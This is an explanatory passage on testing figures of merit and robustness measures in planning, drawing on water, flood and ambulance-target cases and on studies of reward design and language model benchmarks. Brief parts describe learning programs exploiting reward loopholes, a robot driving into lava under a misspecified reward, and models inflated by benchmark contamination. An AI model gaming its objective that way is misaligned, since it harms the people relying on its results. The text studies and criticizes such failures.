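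*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes an early case in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. Their model simulated a varied population deciding how to use energy. Many of its inputs were uncertain, such as how much a rise in energy prices slows economic growth, so they gave each a plausible range. A search algorithm picked 1,611 sets of input values to represent all the possibilities, and the analysts then varied the five inputs that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the technology benefited from large-scale production or people learned about it by adopting it. Finally, analysts using this method search the full range of assumptions for cases that would overturn the recommendation.

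The search for failures can identify the specific conditions in which a plan fails. The Californian water agency's 2005 plan became too expensive only when precipitation fell by at least 10 per cent, the amount soaking into the ground fell by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. A few hand-written scenarios could easily have missed that combination. But the agency had defined failure as high cost, so a future in which the plan stayed cheap and ruined a river would have counted as a success.

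Another RAND study helped Congress decide in 2007 whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The analysts varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of a very large attack and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay. Two government agencies had assumed that Congress would pay none of these losses, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions, and Congress renewed it.

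The study corrected a bad forecast about politicians, but it compared the options by their cost to taxpayers. Congress had created the guarantee because insurers' withdrawal threatened the economies of places such as Manhattan, and the cost to taxpayers is a poor measure of that threat.

Robust Decision Making lets people correct the figure of merit, since they can revise their goals each time they return to the first step. Its designers also defined a robust strategy in 2003 as one with small regret in many futures "using different value measures". If the river authority adds a second measure that subtracts the harm to fisheries, A's lowest score becomes 2 and C ranks first. But someone has to think of the fisheries first, and running the model more often won't help them do that.

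### The largest error a plan can bear

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer, designed info-gap decision theory for planners who have no reliable probabilities. The planner usually starts from a best estimate of some unknown quantity and draws wider and wider ranges around it. The planner also sets a critical loss, the most that the plan can afford to lose. A plan's robustness is the width of the widest range in which even the worst value keeps the loss within that limit:

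robustness of plan r = the largest h for which G(r, q) ≤ Gc for every q in Q(h)

Here G(r, q) is the loss from plan r if the unknown quantity turns out to be q, Gc is the critical loss, and Q(h) is the range of width h.

Suppose a firm must choose between its own trucks and rail without knowing the future price of fuel. At today's price, trucks cost $10,000 a day and rail costs $12,000. Each dollar increase in the fuel price adds $2,000 to the daily cost of trucks and $500 to the daily cost of rail.

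| Most the firm can afford per day | Price rise trucks can bear | Price rise rail can bear |
|---|---|---|
| $12,500 | $1.25 | $1.00 |
| $14,000 | $2.00 | $4.00 |

Which plan is more robust therefore depends on the critical loss. Demanding a lower cost also leaves less room for error, and a firm that insists on paying exactly the $10,000 forecast for trucks has none.

Info-gap and the worst-case rule can lead to different choices. If the firm thinks fuel could rise by up to $2, the worst-case rule favours rail, which would cost at most $13,000, over trucks, which could cost $14,000. But if the firm goes bankrupt above $12,500, either worst case would ruin it. Info-gap then favours trucks, because their cost stays within that limit for a larger rise in fuel prices. Ben-Haim argues that the choice of method should depend on whether planners are more certain of how wrong their estimates could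 be or of what result they need.

Both methods judge the two plans by cost. If trucks damage more of the parts they carry, that damage will not affect the result, however wide a range of fuel prices the firm considers.

### When does more robustness mean a better chance of success?

Ben-Haim also asks when a planner who doesn't know the probabilities can use robustness as a proxy for the probability of success. His main "proxy theorem" covers problems with one uncertain quantity, where the loss only rises, or only falls, as that quantity grows. Under some technical conditions, the more robust of two plans is also the more likely to succeed if and only if the planner's ranges and the true probabilities are "coherent", which roughly means that the ranges capture something about how likely different values are.

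Coherence holds automatically in the fuel example because both plans face the same price. With a limit of $12,500, trucks succeed at every price at which rail does, and at some higher prices. Trucks are therefore at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities of the different prices.

Suppose the railway buys its fuel on long contracts at a separate price. The firm's diesel has a 30 per cent chance of rising by more than $1.25, while the railway's fuel has a 5 per cent chance of rising by more than $1. A planner who uses the same ranges for both prices will still rate trucks as more robust, although rail has a 95 per cent chance of success and trucks have 70 per cent. Using wider ranges for diesel would correct the ranking, but a planner who doesn't know the probabilities may not know to do this.

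Ben-Haim answers that competition selects for coherence, because animals or firms whose ranges fit the probabilities survive more often. This might explain the habits of an animal that makes the same foraging choice every day, but it is little help to a government that will build one dam. He accepts that raising robustness need not raise the chance of success, and cites work by Lior Davidovitch showing that a proxy theorem needs very strict conditions.

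Even where the theorem holds, success means only that the loss stays within the limit. The river authority could prove that plan A is the most likely to meet the target for preventing damage, and A would still be the worst plan in both climates.

The main criticism of info-gap is that it examines only values near the planner's estimate. Suppose a firm expects to deliver 100 parcels a day. One depot can handle 80 to 120, and another can handle 90 to 300. Info-gap gives the first depot a robustness of 20 and the second 10, because the second fails sooner if demand falls. But if the estimate was badly wrong and demand is 200, only the second depot can handle it.

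For this reason, McPhail and colleagues conclude that such a measure, called a radius of stability, is unsuited to deep uncertainty. They add that info-gap assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. Sniedovich (2022) complains that researchers in the field still struggle to handle the radius of stability and Wald's worst-case rule properly. The criticism of such measures is strongest when the estimate is little better than a guess, and weaker for a firm whose fuel forecasts are usually close, since it loses less by looking near them.

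### Different robustness measures choose different plans

Robustness is itself a figure of merit, since the planner gives each plan a robustness score and ranks the plans by it. McPhail and colleagues break the calculation into three choices: first whether to use raw scores, regrets or a simple pass or fail, then which futures to count, and then how to combine the results. Counting only the worst future involves a judgement about risk, as does averaging over all of them.

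In *How robust is a robust policy?*, Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2015) tried several measures of robustness on a fictitious river modelled on one in the Netherlands. They used a computer to search for flood plans covering 100 years, with options such as higher dikes, more space for the river and evacuation. In their initial results, the simplest measure, inspired by the signal-to-noise ratio, produced very cautious plans. Measures that kept a plan's average performance separate from its spread showed how much average performance was lost through caution. Regret measures made the plans easier to compare with each other but gave less information about how well any of them would perform.

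Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How should robustness be defined for water systems planning under change?*, studied water utilities in North Carolina that were preparing for droughts. They compared two regret measures with two that check whether a plan meets set requirements, and found that the choice of measure significantly affected which plan ranked first. In Reed and Herman's *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (2016), the utilities' requirements include reliability above 99 per cent and drought restrictions in fewer than 20 per cent of years. Only the measure that checked several requirements together chose a plan that met them all. It had an advantage, because it was designed to count something close to what was being tested. Still, the other measures used the same simulations and chose plans that fell short of what the utilities had said they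 wanted.

McPhail and colleagues compared ten measures of robustness in three water-planning cases. The table gives the share of pairs of plans that two measures ranked in the same order.

| Case and figure of merit | Worst case v. regret | Worst case v. average | Worst case v. best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, reliable water supply | 46% | 41% | 49% |
| Lake Como, avoiding floods | 98% | 95% | 49% |
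| Lake Como, water for irrigation | 90% | 90% | 68% |
| Dutch river, flood damage | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Dutch river, casualties | 89% | 100% | 82% |

The figures for Adelaide are low because many of the 72 plans had a reliability of zero in their worst scenario, so the worst-case rule ranked them equally while the other rules ranked them differently. Elsewhere, the worst-case, regret and average rules mostly agreed.

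Agreement between robustness rules is weak evidence that a plan is good. At Lake Como in Italy, the operators can store water for farmers in summer, but a full lake is more likely to flood the town. Researchers had selected the 19 operating policies so that, in the past climate, any policy that did better than another on floods did worse on irrigation. Changing the robustness rule from worst case to regret reorders a few pairs of policies, but changing the figure of merit from flood control to irrigation can reverse the whole ranking.

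The Dutch case, which is also fictitious, shows how a robustness analysis can omit something that matters. Earlier studies had scored the plans on cost as well as damage and casualties. McPhail and colleagues dropped cost because it hardly varied between scenarios, which was reasonable because they only wanted to compare robustness measures. A planner who did the same before choosing a plan would repeat the river authority's mistake of leaving out something that differs between plans but hardly varies between scenarios.

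Kwakkel and Haasnoot recommend using several robustness measures, which helps a planner see how much the answer depends on attitudes to risk. This doesn't test the underlying figure of merit, since plan A ranked first under the worst-case, regret and average rules. RAND's *Are Robustness Measures Robust?* goes further and criticises attempts to fit a measure of robustness into an optimisation at all, although it considers robustness itself desirable.

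### Is "good enough in many futures" a sound rule?

Some researchers defend robustness as a standard of rational choice in its own right. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011), which Ben-Haim co-wrote, proposes "robust satisficing" when nobody can attach meaningful probabilities to the outcomes. The planner decides what result would be satisfactory, then chooses the plan that achieves it under the widest range of conditions, rather than the plan with the best expected result.

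Mogensen and Thorstad assess the version of this rule used with Robust Decision Making. One objection is that it relies on hidden probabilities. A planner who prefers a plan because it succeeds in 150 of 200 futures rather than 100 seems to be treating the futures as equally likely, the kind of assumption the method was meant to avoid. They suggest a partial reply for planners who count probability distributions instead of futures. If the evidence doesn't single out any distribution as correct, a count of distributions need not be a probability. But exactly one future will happen, so they find the objection harder to answer when the planner counts futures.

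They also argue that the planner should count the cases where a plan is good enough, rather than those where it is best. They treat each probability distribution as a voter. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone. If somebody splits the combined policy into two versions with different subsidies, each may get 30 per cent, and the tax wins with 40. Splitting the policy does no harm if voters can approve every policy they find satisfactory, because most of those who approve one version will approve the other. This matters in planning because anyone can divide a plan into as many versions as they like.

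The argument works only if "good enough" is a fixed standard. Robust Decision Making usually defines it by regret, which depends on the other plans on the list. Suppose the river authority accepts any plan whose regret is at most 2 in both climates, and Plan A passes. If the authority then adds a plan that scores 12 in the first climate and 1 in the second, A's regret in the first climate rises from 2 to 4, so A fails even though its own scores haven't changed. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute threshold. They add that a catastrophe no available plan could have prevented is still a catastrophe, even though every plan's regret might be zero.

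Lempert and his co-authors defended regret by arguing that decision-makers don't want to look foolish in hindsight. That concern matters to officials, but less to the people who live with the result.

Mogensen and Thorstad do not claim to have settled the matter. Approval voting may be better than counting only first choices, but other voting methods also use more than first choices and need no threshold. There is no track record to consult, because the policies in question play out over decades or centuries. Mogensen and Thorstad also discuss only uncertainty about facts, not uncertainty about values. A plan could meet one of their example fixed standards, a minimum level of GDP per head, in every future while destroying something GDP does not measure.

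### Keeping good options open

An older meaning of robustness offers more protection. *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions* considers a company that will build factories over several years. The scheme that looks best today may turn out badly before the company finishes it. The company can guard against this by choosing early, irreversible steps that keep as many good schemes as possible open.

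Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues turned this into a measure. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Robustness Analysis* gives it as

robustness of a first step = (acceptable final options still open after it) / (all acceptable final options)

Suppose the river authority accepts any plan that scores at least 6 in both climates, so A and C qualify. It could begin A by demolishing the present defences, a first step that leaves only A possible and has a robustness of 1/2. Or it could begin A on new ground and leave the old defences standing, which keeps both plans possible and has a robustness of 1. If the fisheries then start to decline, an authority that kept the old defences can stop and return to C, provided the first works have done little damage, while one that demolished them has to finish A.

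The worst-case and regret rules, as applied to the three plans, assume that the authority will carry out its chosen plan to the end. Rosenhead's measure rates plans higher if they let the authority change course, which is useful whether it has learned something new about the climate or about its own goals.

The protection is incomplete, because the planner still uses today's figure to decide which final options are acceptable. If the authority requires a score of at least 7, only A qualifies. Both first steps then have a robustness of 1, so robustness gives no reason to keep the old defences. A lenient standard keeps more options open, including some that will look better once somebody corrects the figure.

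Counting options, like counting votes, can give too much weight to variants of the same thing. If engineers draw up ten acceptable versions of A, demolition leaves ten of 11 options open and scores 0.91, but it destroys the option the authority will need. A planner who worries about the objective should keep different kinds of options open, even if there are only a few. Flexibility can also cost money, since someone has to maintain the old defences in the meantime.

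An open option is useful only if the planner finds out in time that it is needed. According to Lempert and colleagues, the Californian agency could have kept its original early investments and cut the number of high-cost cases from nearly 120 to about 30 just by checking its plan every five years and correcting it if necessary. Each check would look at whether the gap between projected supply and demand had grown too large, which is a good way to notice a coming shortage. But a river authority that keeps its old defences and checks only flood damage will have no reason to go back to them while the fisheries decline.

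## How can a figure of merit be tested before it is optimised?

The river authority could have found its mistake by asking what the new defences would do besides preventing flood damage, without needing a better climate model. Planners can ask questions like this about any figure of merit before optimising it. It makes sense to start with the tests that need only thought and finish with the one that needs data on past results.

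### Asking why each objective matters

The planner first lists everything the plan should achieve and asks why each item matters. The machinery firm wants to deliver within 48 hours so that customers don't run out of parts. Running out matters because an idle machine costs the customer money, and a customer who loses money buys elsewhere. The planner keeps asking why until they reach something that matters for its own sake, which is a fundamental objective. In the standard method, as *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* describes it, the planner then splits each fundamental objective into parts until they can measure every part.

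Tracing the chain upwards shows where it can break, for instance when a part arrives on time but damaged. The same paper explores the reverse procedure, in which a decision-maker starts with a given list of measures and works out which objectives they serve and how well they predict each one. This suits a planner who inherits a figure of merit.

This test identifies measures that serve no deeper aim, or serve one only under certain conditions. It misses objectives that nobody lists, and Bond and colleagues found that people leave out many of their own.

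### Five properties of a good measure

Each objective then needs a measure. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, give five properties a measure should have. Applied to deliveries, they work roughly like this:

- **Unambiguous:** two people who see the same result record the same score. "On time" fails if one depot counts from the order and another from the dispatch.
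- **Comprehensive:** the measure covers the whole range of results. A yes-or-no record of the 48-hour standard treats a delay of an hour like a delay of a month.
- **Direct:** it describes the result people care about. Hours until the machine runs again would be direct, and hours until the van arrives are not.
- **Operational:** the firm can get the data in practice and use them to weigh one objective against another.
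- **Understandable:** the people who use the score know what it means.

Keeney and Gregory also distinguish natural, constructed and proxy measures. A natural measure uses a familiar unit, such as deaths or dollars. A constructed measure is a scale made for the purpose, such as five described levels of damage to a fishery. A proxy measure is indirect, such as emissions used in place of illness.

The properties often conflict. For McKean's firm, total profit was direct but not operational. The checklist also applies to one objective at a time, so every measure can pass even if the planner weights them badly.

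### Imagining the winner and comparing pairs

Next, the planner imagines the plan with the highest possible score and asks whether anyone would want it. Hitch did this when he imagined keeping the convoy in harbour. The theorem about incomplete objectives suggests a more methodical way to find such plans. The planner sets each thing the figure leaves out to its worst level and checks whether the score falls. If it doesn't, nothing in the figure protects that thing.

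A figure that fails this test can still be usable when there are few options, as average speed may be for comparing a handful of junction designs. A bad figure can also pass if the planner didn't think of the plan that a computer would find.

Comparing pairs of plans takes less imagination. The planner picks two plans, a and b, where a is clearly better, and checks that F(a) is higher than F(b). If both plans are available and F(b) is higher, that one pair proves that the figure is not valid for ranking. The most informative pairs involve a trade-off, since nearly any figure will give a higher score to a plan that is better in every respect. It also helps to compare two plans that differ only in something the figure omits. The figure will score them equally, and the planner can ask how much the difference matters.

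Finally, a planner with records can compare past changes in the figure with past changes in the goal, such as whether more customers stayed when the firm's on-time rate rose. Changes are better evidence than levels, because a depot with punctual vans may have loyal customers for some other reason. Comparing whole trials in medicine follows the same idea and has the same weakness: the next plan or treatment may work differently from all the earlier ones.

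### An audit of objectives for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tried tests like these on published work. They collected 19 papers in which a program learned to drive by reinforcement learning and examined ten closely, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. They devised eight checks. Failing any of the first four identifies a fault in the objective, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

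| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a way of driving instead of a result? | 13 of 19 papers clearly did |
| Does it prefer a trip that people agree is worse? | 7 of 9 objectives did |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 did |
| Does the trained program exploit a loophole? | One mild case |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | Not counted |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | Not counted |
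| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Does the paper leave out part of the task's definition? | 9 of 10 did |

Many papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues repeat the textbook advice to score what the car achieves and let the program work out how to achieve it.

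For the paired test, they compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten objectives, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score. This can happen when an objective rewards progress too much. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 20 for a crash. Crashing five kilometres into a trip then scores 50 − 20 = 30, while staying parked scores zero.

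The two objectives that preferred the parked car could still have valued safety far too little. To find out, Knox and colleagues added a successful trip and calculated the chance of success, p, at which the objective is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

With invented scores of 100 for success, 0 for staying parked and −900 for a crash, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the probability of success, p, is 0.9. The car then completes nine trips for every crash. If a trip is ten kilometres and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 95 kilometres, and any car that does better than this scores higher on average than one that stays parked. A designer who would accept only one crash per million kilometres would need a crash score of about minus ten million.

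The calculation makes the penalty easier to judge by converting it into a crash rate. Few people would call one crash every 95 kilometres acceptable driving, even though a penalty of 900 sounds severe next to a reward of 100.

The researchers used American crash figures to decide what crash rate was acceptable. The United States lets 16- and 17-year-olds drive and forbids drunk driving, which gives very rough limits on the risk society will tolerate. Under even the strictest of the nine objectives, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver of that age and still be rated acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply, but the others fell so far short of the limits that it hardly matters how rough those limits are.

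A program that faces a huge crash penalty from the start may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the program improves. The small penalty is only an aid to learning, and the final objective is still the one the designer wants.

### Tuning an objective by trial and error

The usual way of designing such objectives is to try one, watch what the program does, adjust the numbers and try again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to do this for a very simple task. A simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. The true goal was known exactly: to keep the creature from being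 hungry for as many of its 200 time steps as possible.

The participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the final objectives led to the right behaviour. In the hardest layouts, with food and water in opposite corners, only 47 per cent did.

One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best plan under this objective is to stand at the water and drink forever, earning 0.3 points a step and never eating, even though each number looks sensible. A trip to the food earns more for a while, but then thirst returns and each step of the walk back scores −1.

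Most participants made the mistake of ranking moments by how good they were, without adding up the points over a whole run. Comparing two complete plans would have exposed this mistake: one in which the creature drinks forever, and one in which it goes back and forth.

Participants could also have used the true goal alone as the reward, since every available learning method could handle it, but 97 per cent of participants added something to it.

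Tuning also fitted the objective to the particular learning method. Of 22 people who had tried several objectives and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried an objective that did much better with at least one standard method than the one they submitted. In separate computer experiments with 5,196 objectives, changing a single setting of the learning method almost completely changed which objectives worked best.

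This was one toy task with a time limit, so the percentages may not carry over to real projects. Its designers also knew the true goal, which most planners don't. A planner who adjusts the weights until the recommended plan looks right has tested the figure of merit only on the cases already tried, with the search method already in use.

### Construct validity

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to validate a test of a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, when no single outcome shows who has more of it. Researchers use theory to predict what the quality should go along with, then check whether the test scores fit those predictions. Cronbach and Meehl called this construct validity, where the construct is the unobservable quality.

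Later researchers distinguished several kinds of evidence. For a survey score meant to measure customer satisfaction, they would be:

- **Face validity:** the questions look as if they are about satisfaction.
- **Content validity:** they cover every important part of it, including the condition of the goods.
- **Predictive validity:** high scorers go on to buy again.
- **Convergent validity:** the score agrees with other measures of satisfaction, such as the number of complaints.
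- **Discriminant validity:** it does not simply follow something else, such as how cheerful the customer is.

Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, set out the last two with Donald Fiske in 1959. Samuel Messick later argued that all these kinds belong to one judgement about whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores. He included the consequences of using the scores in that judgement. A survey that is valid for finding unhappy customers may not be valid for setting managers' bonuses, because managers will then try to influence the survey results. Messick also named two general faults. A test can leave out part of the construct, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant.

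### What 445 benchmarks measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used these ideas to assess language model benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found at least one weakness in nearly all of them.

About 78 per cent of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27 per cent took some of their questions from whatever was easily available. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or gave the uncertainty in their results, and 53 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Some of these judgements were subjective, and two reviewers coding the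 same paper agreed only moderately.

Questions that are easy to find can be unrepresentative in ways nobody intended. For example, examiners who set a mathematics paper to be taken without calculators choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model can do well on the paper and still fail with larger numbers.

The reviewers make eight recommendations, which apply to most figures of merit with little change:

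1. Define what the benchmark should measure, and say what it leaves out.
2. Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole range of tasks.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Check whether models have already seen the questions, and keep some questions secret.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors.
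8. Argue explicitly that the benchmark measures what it claims to.

They illustrate the list with GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, which they judge generally valid for testing school mathematics. Calling it a test of logical reasoning would need further argument, since the problems also require reading comprehension. Models did noticeably worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because some had been trained on the originals.

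According to Bean and colleagues, even honest developers can make a benchmark less informative over time, because they keep the methods that score well on it. Checking a benchmark once, before anyone has competed on it, is therefore not enough. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the convergent and discriminant checks and applies them to 56 AI benchmarks.

### Eight minutes to reach a patient

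A planner deciding where ambulances should wait for calls could choose the sites that let crews reach the largest share of emergencies within eight minutes. England's ambulance services worked towards this measure for years, so there is evidence of what happened when it was used as a target. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe the target of reaching 75 per cent of possibly life-threatening (category A) calls within eight minutes. From 2002 the government rated each service publicly, and a service that missed the target badly could receive no stars and its chief executive could lose the job.

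A fast ambulance response matters when a patient's heart has stopped, because each minute before someone restarts it reduces the chance of survival. Officials estimated that meeting the response-time target could save as many as 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 having heart attacks. But cardiac arrests make up less than 5 per cent of ambulance work, according to *Prioritizing novel and existing ambulance performance measures through expert and lay consensus*. The BBC's *How scrapping targets could help ambulances* explains that stroke patients need to reach a properly equipped stroke unit within an hour, and that it hardly matters whether the crew arrives in eight minutes or 12. So for most patients, a faster arrival is only weakly linked to a better outcome, or the outcome also depends on steps that the figure doesn't measure.

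**Does the measure have the five properties?** It is understandable, and it uses data that services collect anyway. It was ambiguous, because each service decided for itself what counted as category A, and the share of calls in that category varied fivefold. It is not comprehensive, because arriving after nine minutes counts the same as arriving after 40. (A second target, for 95 per cent of category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes, partly made up for this.) It is also indirect, because it records when a vehicle arrives but not what the crew does.

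One test is to imagine the plan that would score best. If ambulance services are scored on how quickly someone reaches the patient, that plan would put every ambulance in a town, where calls are more frequent because people live close together. It would also send the nearest paramedic on a motorbike to every call to record an arrival, even if the patient needed a vehicle with a bed. Staff alleged that some services did concentrate ambulances in towns at the expense of rural patients. *The Ambulance Response Programme* (Turner, 2017) lists cars sent to "stop the clock", several vehicles sent to one patient, and long waits for a vehicle that could take the patient to hospital. Foreseeing such plans requires no medical knowledge, though they are easier to imagine after they have happened.

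**Does the figure order clear pairs correctly?** Health Business' *Wales to make changes to ambulance response* gives a popular example in which a response counts as a failure if the crew takes longer than eight minutes and the patient lives, but as a success if the crew arrives within eight minutes and the patient dies. This is weaker evidence against the target than it sounds, because luck affects any single case and a good measure of ambulance care would also rate some responses as good even though the patient died.

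Comparing two layouts of ambulance stations is a fairer test. Suppose that the first layout reaches 76 of every 100 cardiac arrests in just under eight minutes and the other 24 in 18 minutes. The second reaches 70 in five minutes and 30 in nine. Survival declines smoothly with time, and the figures in *Timing is survival*, a modelling study of four Norwegian municipalities, imply that each extra minute removes about 7 per cent of the remaining chance. If 8 per cent of patients survive when help takes eight minutes, close to a Scottish estimate that Bevan and Hamblin cite, the results are:

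| | First layout | Second layout |
|---|---|---|
| Reached within eight minutes | 76% | 70% |
| Meets the 75% target | Yes | No |
| Survivors per 100 cardiac arrests | 7.0 | 9.2 |

The layout that saves fewer people scores higher on this figure of merit, because arriving in five minutes scores the same as arriving in eight, and arriving in 18 minutes scores the same as arriving in nine.

**Did the goal improve when the figure did?** The number of English services meeting the target rose from three in 2000–01 to 26 in 2004–05, out of about 31. Some of the gain was false, because around a third of services had altered times by hand. Investigators found this partly from sudden drops in the number of responses recorded just after eight minutes compared with just before. They estimated that even the worst alterations added no more than 6 per cent to a service's result, while results improved by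 as much as 20 per cent, so many crews really were arriving sooner.

The public ratings did not measure whether more patients survived. Bevan and Hamblin wanted ambulance services to also report how often crews restarted a patient's heart. If that rate had stayed flat while reported response times improved, people would have had reason to ask how the times had improved.

Studies of individual patients give little support to the eight-minute limit outside cardiac arrest. Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Ambulance Response Programme*, cite British research on 12,319 patients with apparently life-threatening emergencies, which found that those who waited more than eight minutes were no more likely to die, after adjusting for differences between patients and services. The adjustment may be imperfect, since crews might reach the sickest patients fastest, which would hide a benefit of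 faster response.

### Changing the ambulance target

The National Audit Office's *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017) describes an eight-minute target that also covered strokes and heart attacks. Turner and colleagues report that nearly half of all emergency calls came under it. To meet it, call handlers often sent a vehicle before they knew what was wrong. A trial in England gave them up to four more minutes to assess all but the most urgent calls. Compared with services that had not changed, 23 of 30 indicators improved and two got worse, both for less urgent calls. Turner and colleagues estimated that the change could free over 10,000 vehicle responses a week nationally.

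The eight-minute figure may have improved partly because the clock started later. But crews also reached the most urgent patients sooner, and the clock's starting point for those calls had not changed. Sending vehicles early to protect the figure seems to have made them unavailable to patients who needed them more.

A further trial reduced the share of calls needing an eight-minute response to between 6 and 11 per cent. It had no comparison group, so Turner and colleagues could say only that the new system was different and that they found no sign of harm to patients. Hunt (2017), then Health Secretary, announced the findings and recommendations for reform that July.

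Ambulance crews in England now have a target of reaching the most urgent patients in seven minutes on average, and nine in ten of them within 15 minutes, according to *Modelling emergency response times for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest (OHCA) patients*. The Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* reports that the clock stops only when the most appropriate response arrives, and that services have consistently missed the targets since early 2021.

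The new standard does better on the tests. In the example, the first layout averages 10.4 minutes and the second 6.2, so the average ranks them correctly. A motorbike no longer stops the clock for a patient who needs a bed. But someone must decide which response is most appropriate, so the measure is more open to interpretation than the old one. An average over all calls can also still favour towns. *Coverage versus response time objectives in ambulance location* (Jánošíková, Jankovič and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes siting ambulances by both the average response time for all patients and the share of high-priority patients reached within a short limit.

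Wales kept the eight-minute target until 2025, when the Welsh Government (2025) reported that a review had found no evidence that it improved outcomes. The NHS Wales Joint Commissioning Committee's *Ambulance Performance Framework FAQ* now gives the main measure for cardiac arrests as the share of patients whose heartbeat is restored and maintained until they reach hospital. The ambulance service still expects to arrive in six to eight minutes on average. The committee's *Changes to ambulance response protocols for 999 emergency calls* described a one-year pilot that would become permanent from August 2026 if successful.

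A restored heartbeat is much closer to survival than an arrival time, but it is still a surrogate endpoint. A treatment could restart more hearts without more patients surviving to leave hospital, in which case a restored heartbeat would not meet Prentice's criteria as a surrogate for survival.

### Can anyone test a figure without knowing the true goal?

All of these tests seem to need access to the true goal, but planners use a proxy because they can't judge plans by that goal.

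But the tests require much less than a full measure, because a few clear judgements can show that a figure of merit is wrong, although no number of them can prove it right. Knox and colleagues point out that people find it hard to give scores that are consistent with utility theory but can sometimes easily say which of two trips is better. Anyone can tell that a parked car is better than a crashed one without putting a price on injuries. The researchers also didn't need to know exactly how much risk society accepts, because the objectives failed against even a very generous limit.

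A more serious difficulty is that people's clearest judgements are about familiar plans, and a search may find unfamiliar ones. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer specified rewards through a program that recognises types of terrain. When the robot meets lava, which is new to the program, the calculated reward is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in. The designer could easily have ranked lava below grass, but never thought to compare them.

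Testing more pairs at random doesn't help much. A hundred random pairs will probably miss a rare plan with a hugely inflated score, but a full search will find it.

The planner can instead run the search first, without acting on the result, and ask people to compare its top few plans with the status quo. This tests the figure on the plans where it is most likely to fail. If people prefer the status quo, the figure is not valid even for finding improvements. They need to see descriptions of the plans, including effects the figure omits, because the scores alone would repeat the figure's mistakes.

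If the planner then adjusts the figure and searches again until nobody objects, they are using the same trial and error that misled Booth and colleagues' participants. Setting aside some pairs at the start and using them only to check the final version gives some protection. Repeated repairs are also the warning sign in Hitch's second rule.

Some plans are too hard to compare even in pairs. Residents can say whether they would swap a healthy fishery for a higher flood wall, but not which of two walls will leave more fish in 30 years. If experts don't know either, ranking the walls by their effect on fish is no easier than scoring them.

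## What should a planner do when no available figure is fully valid?

A planner who finds fault with every available figure still has to choose a plan. The planner can keep the objectives separate, look beyond the top-scoring plan, search less hard, or revise the figure as results come in. Each response requires knowledge the planner may not have, and most give up some of the gain a good figure would have delivered.

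### Keeping the objectives apart

Suppose the river authority has learned about the harm to fisheries but can't agree on how much flood protection a healthy fishery is worth. It can still score every plan on both objectives and discard any plan if another does at least as well on both and better on at least one. The remaining plans form the Pareto set. Replacing one of these plans with another that does better on one objective always means doing worse on the other.

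Here are the authority's three plans and a new one, D, with flood damage averaged over the two climates:

| Plan | Damage prevented | Harm to fisheries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 0 |
| D | 6.5 | 3 |

B prevents more damage than D and does less harm, so the authority drops D. The table also shows that moving from A to B gives up half a point of flood protection to avoid four points of harm. Many people would accept that trade without working out an exact price for fish.

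Dropping inferior plans narrows the choice less as the number of objectives grows. If 100 plans have random, independent scores, about five remain on average with two objectives, 14 with three and 44 with five. Someone then has to choose among the remaining plans, and Hitch doubted that analysts should leave that choice to the customer.

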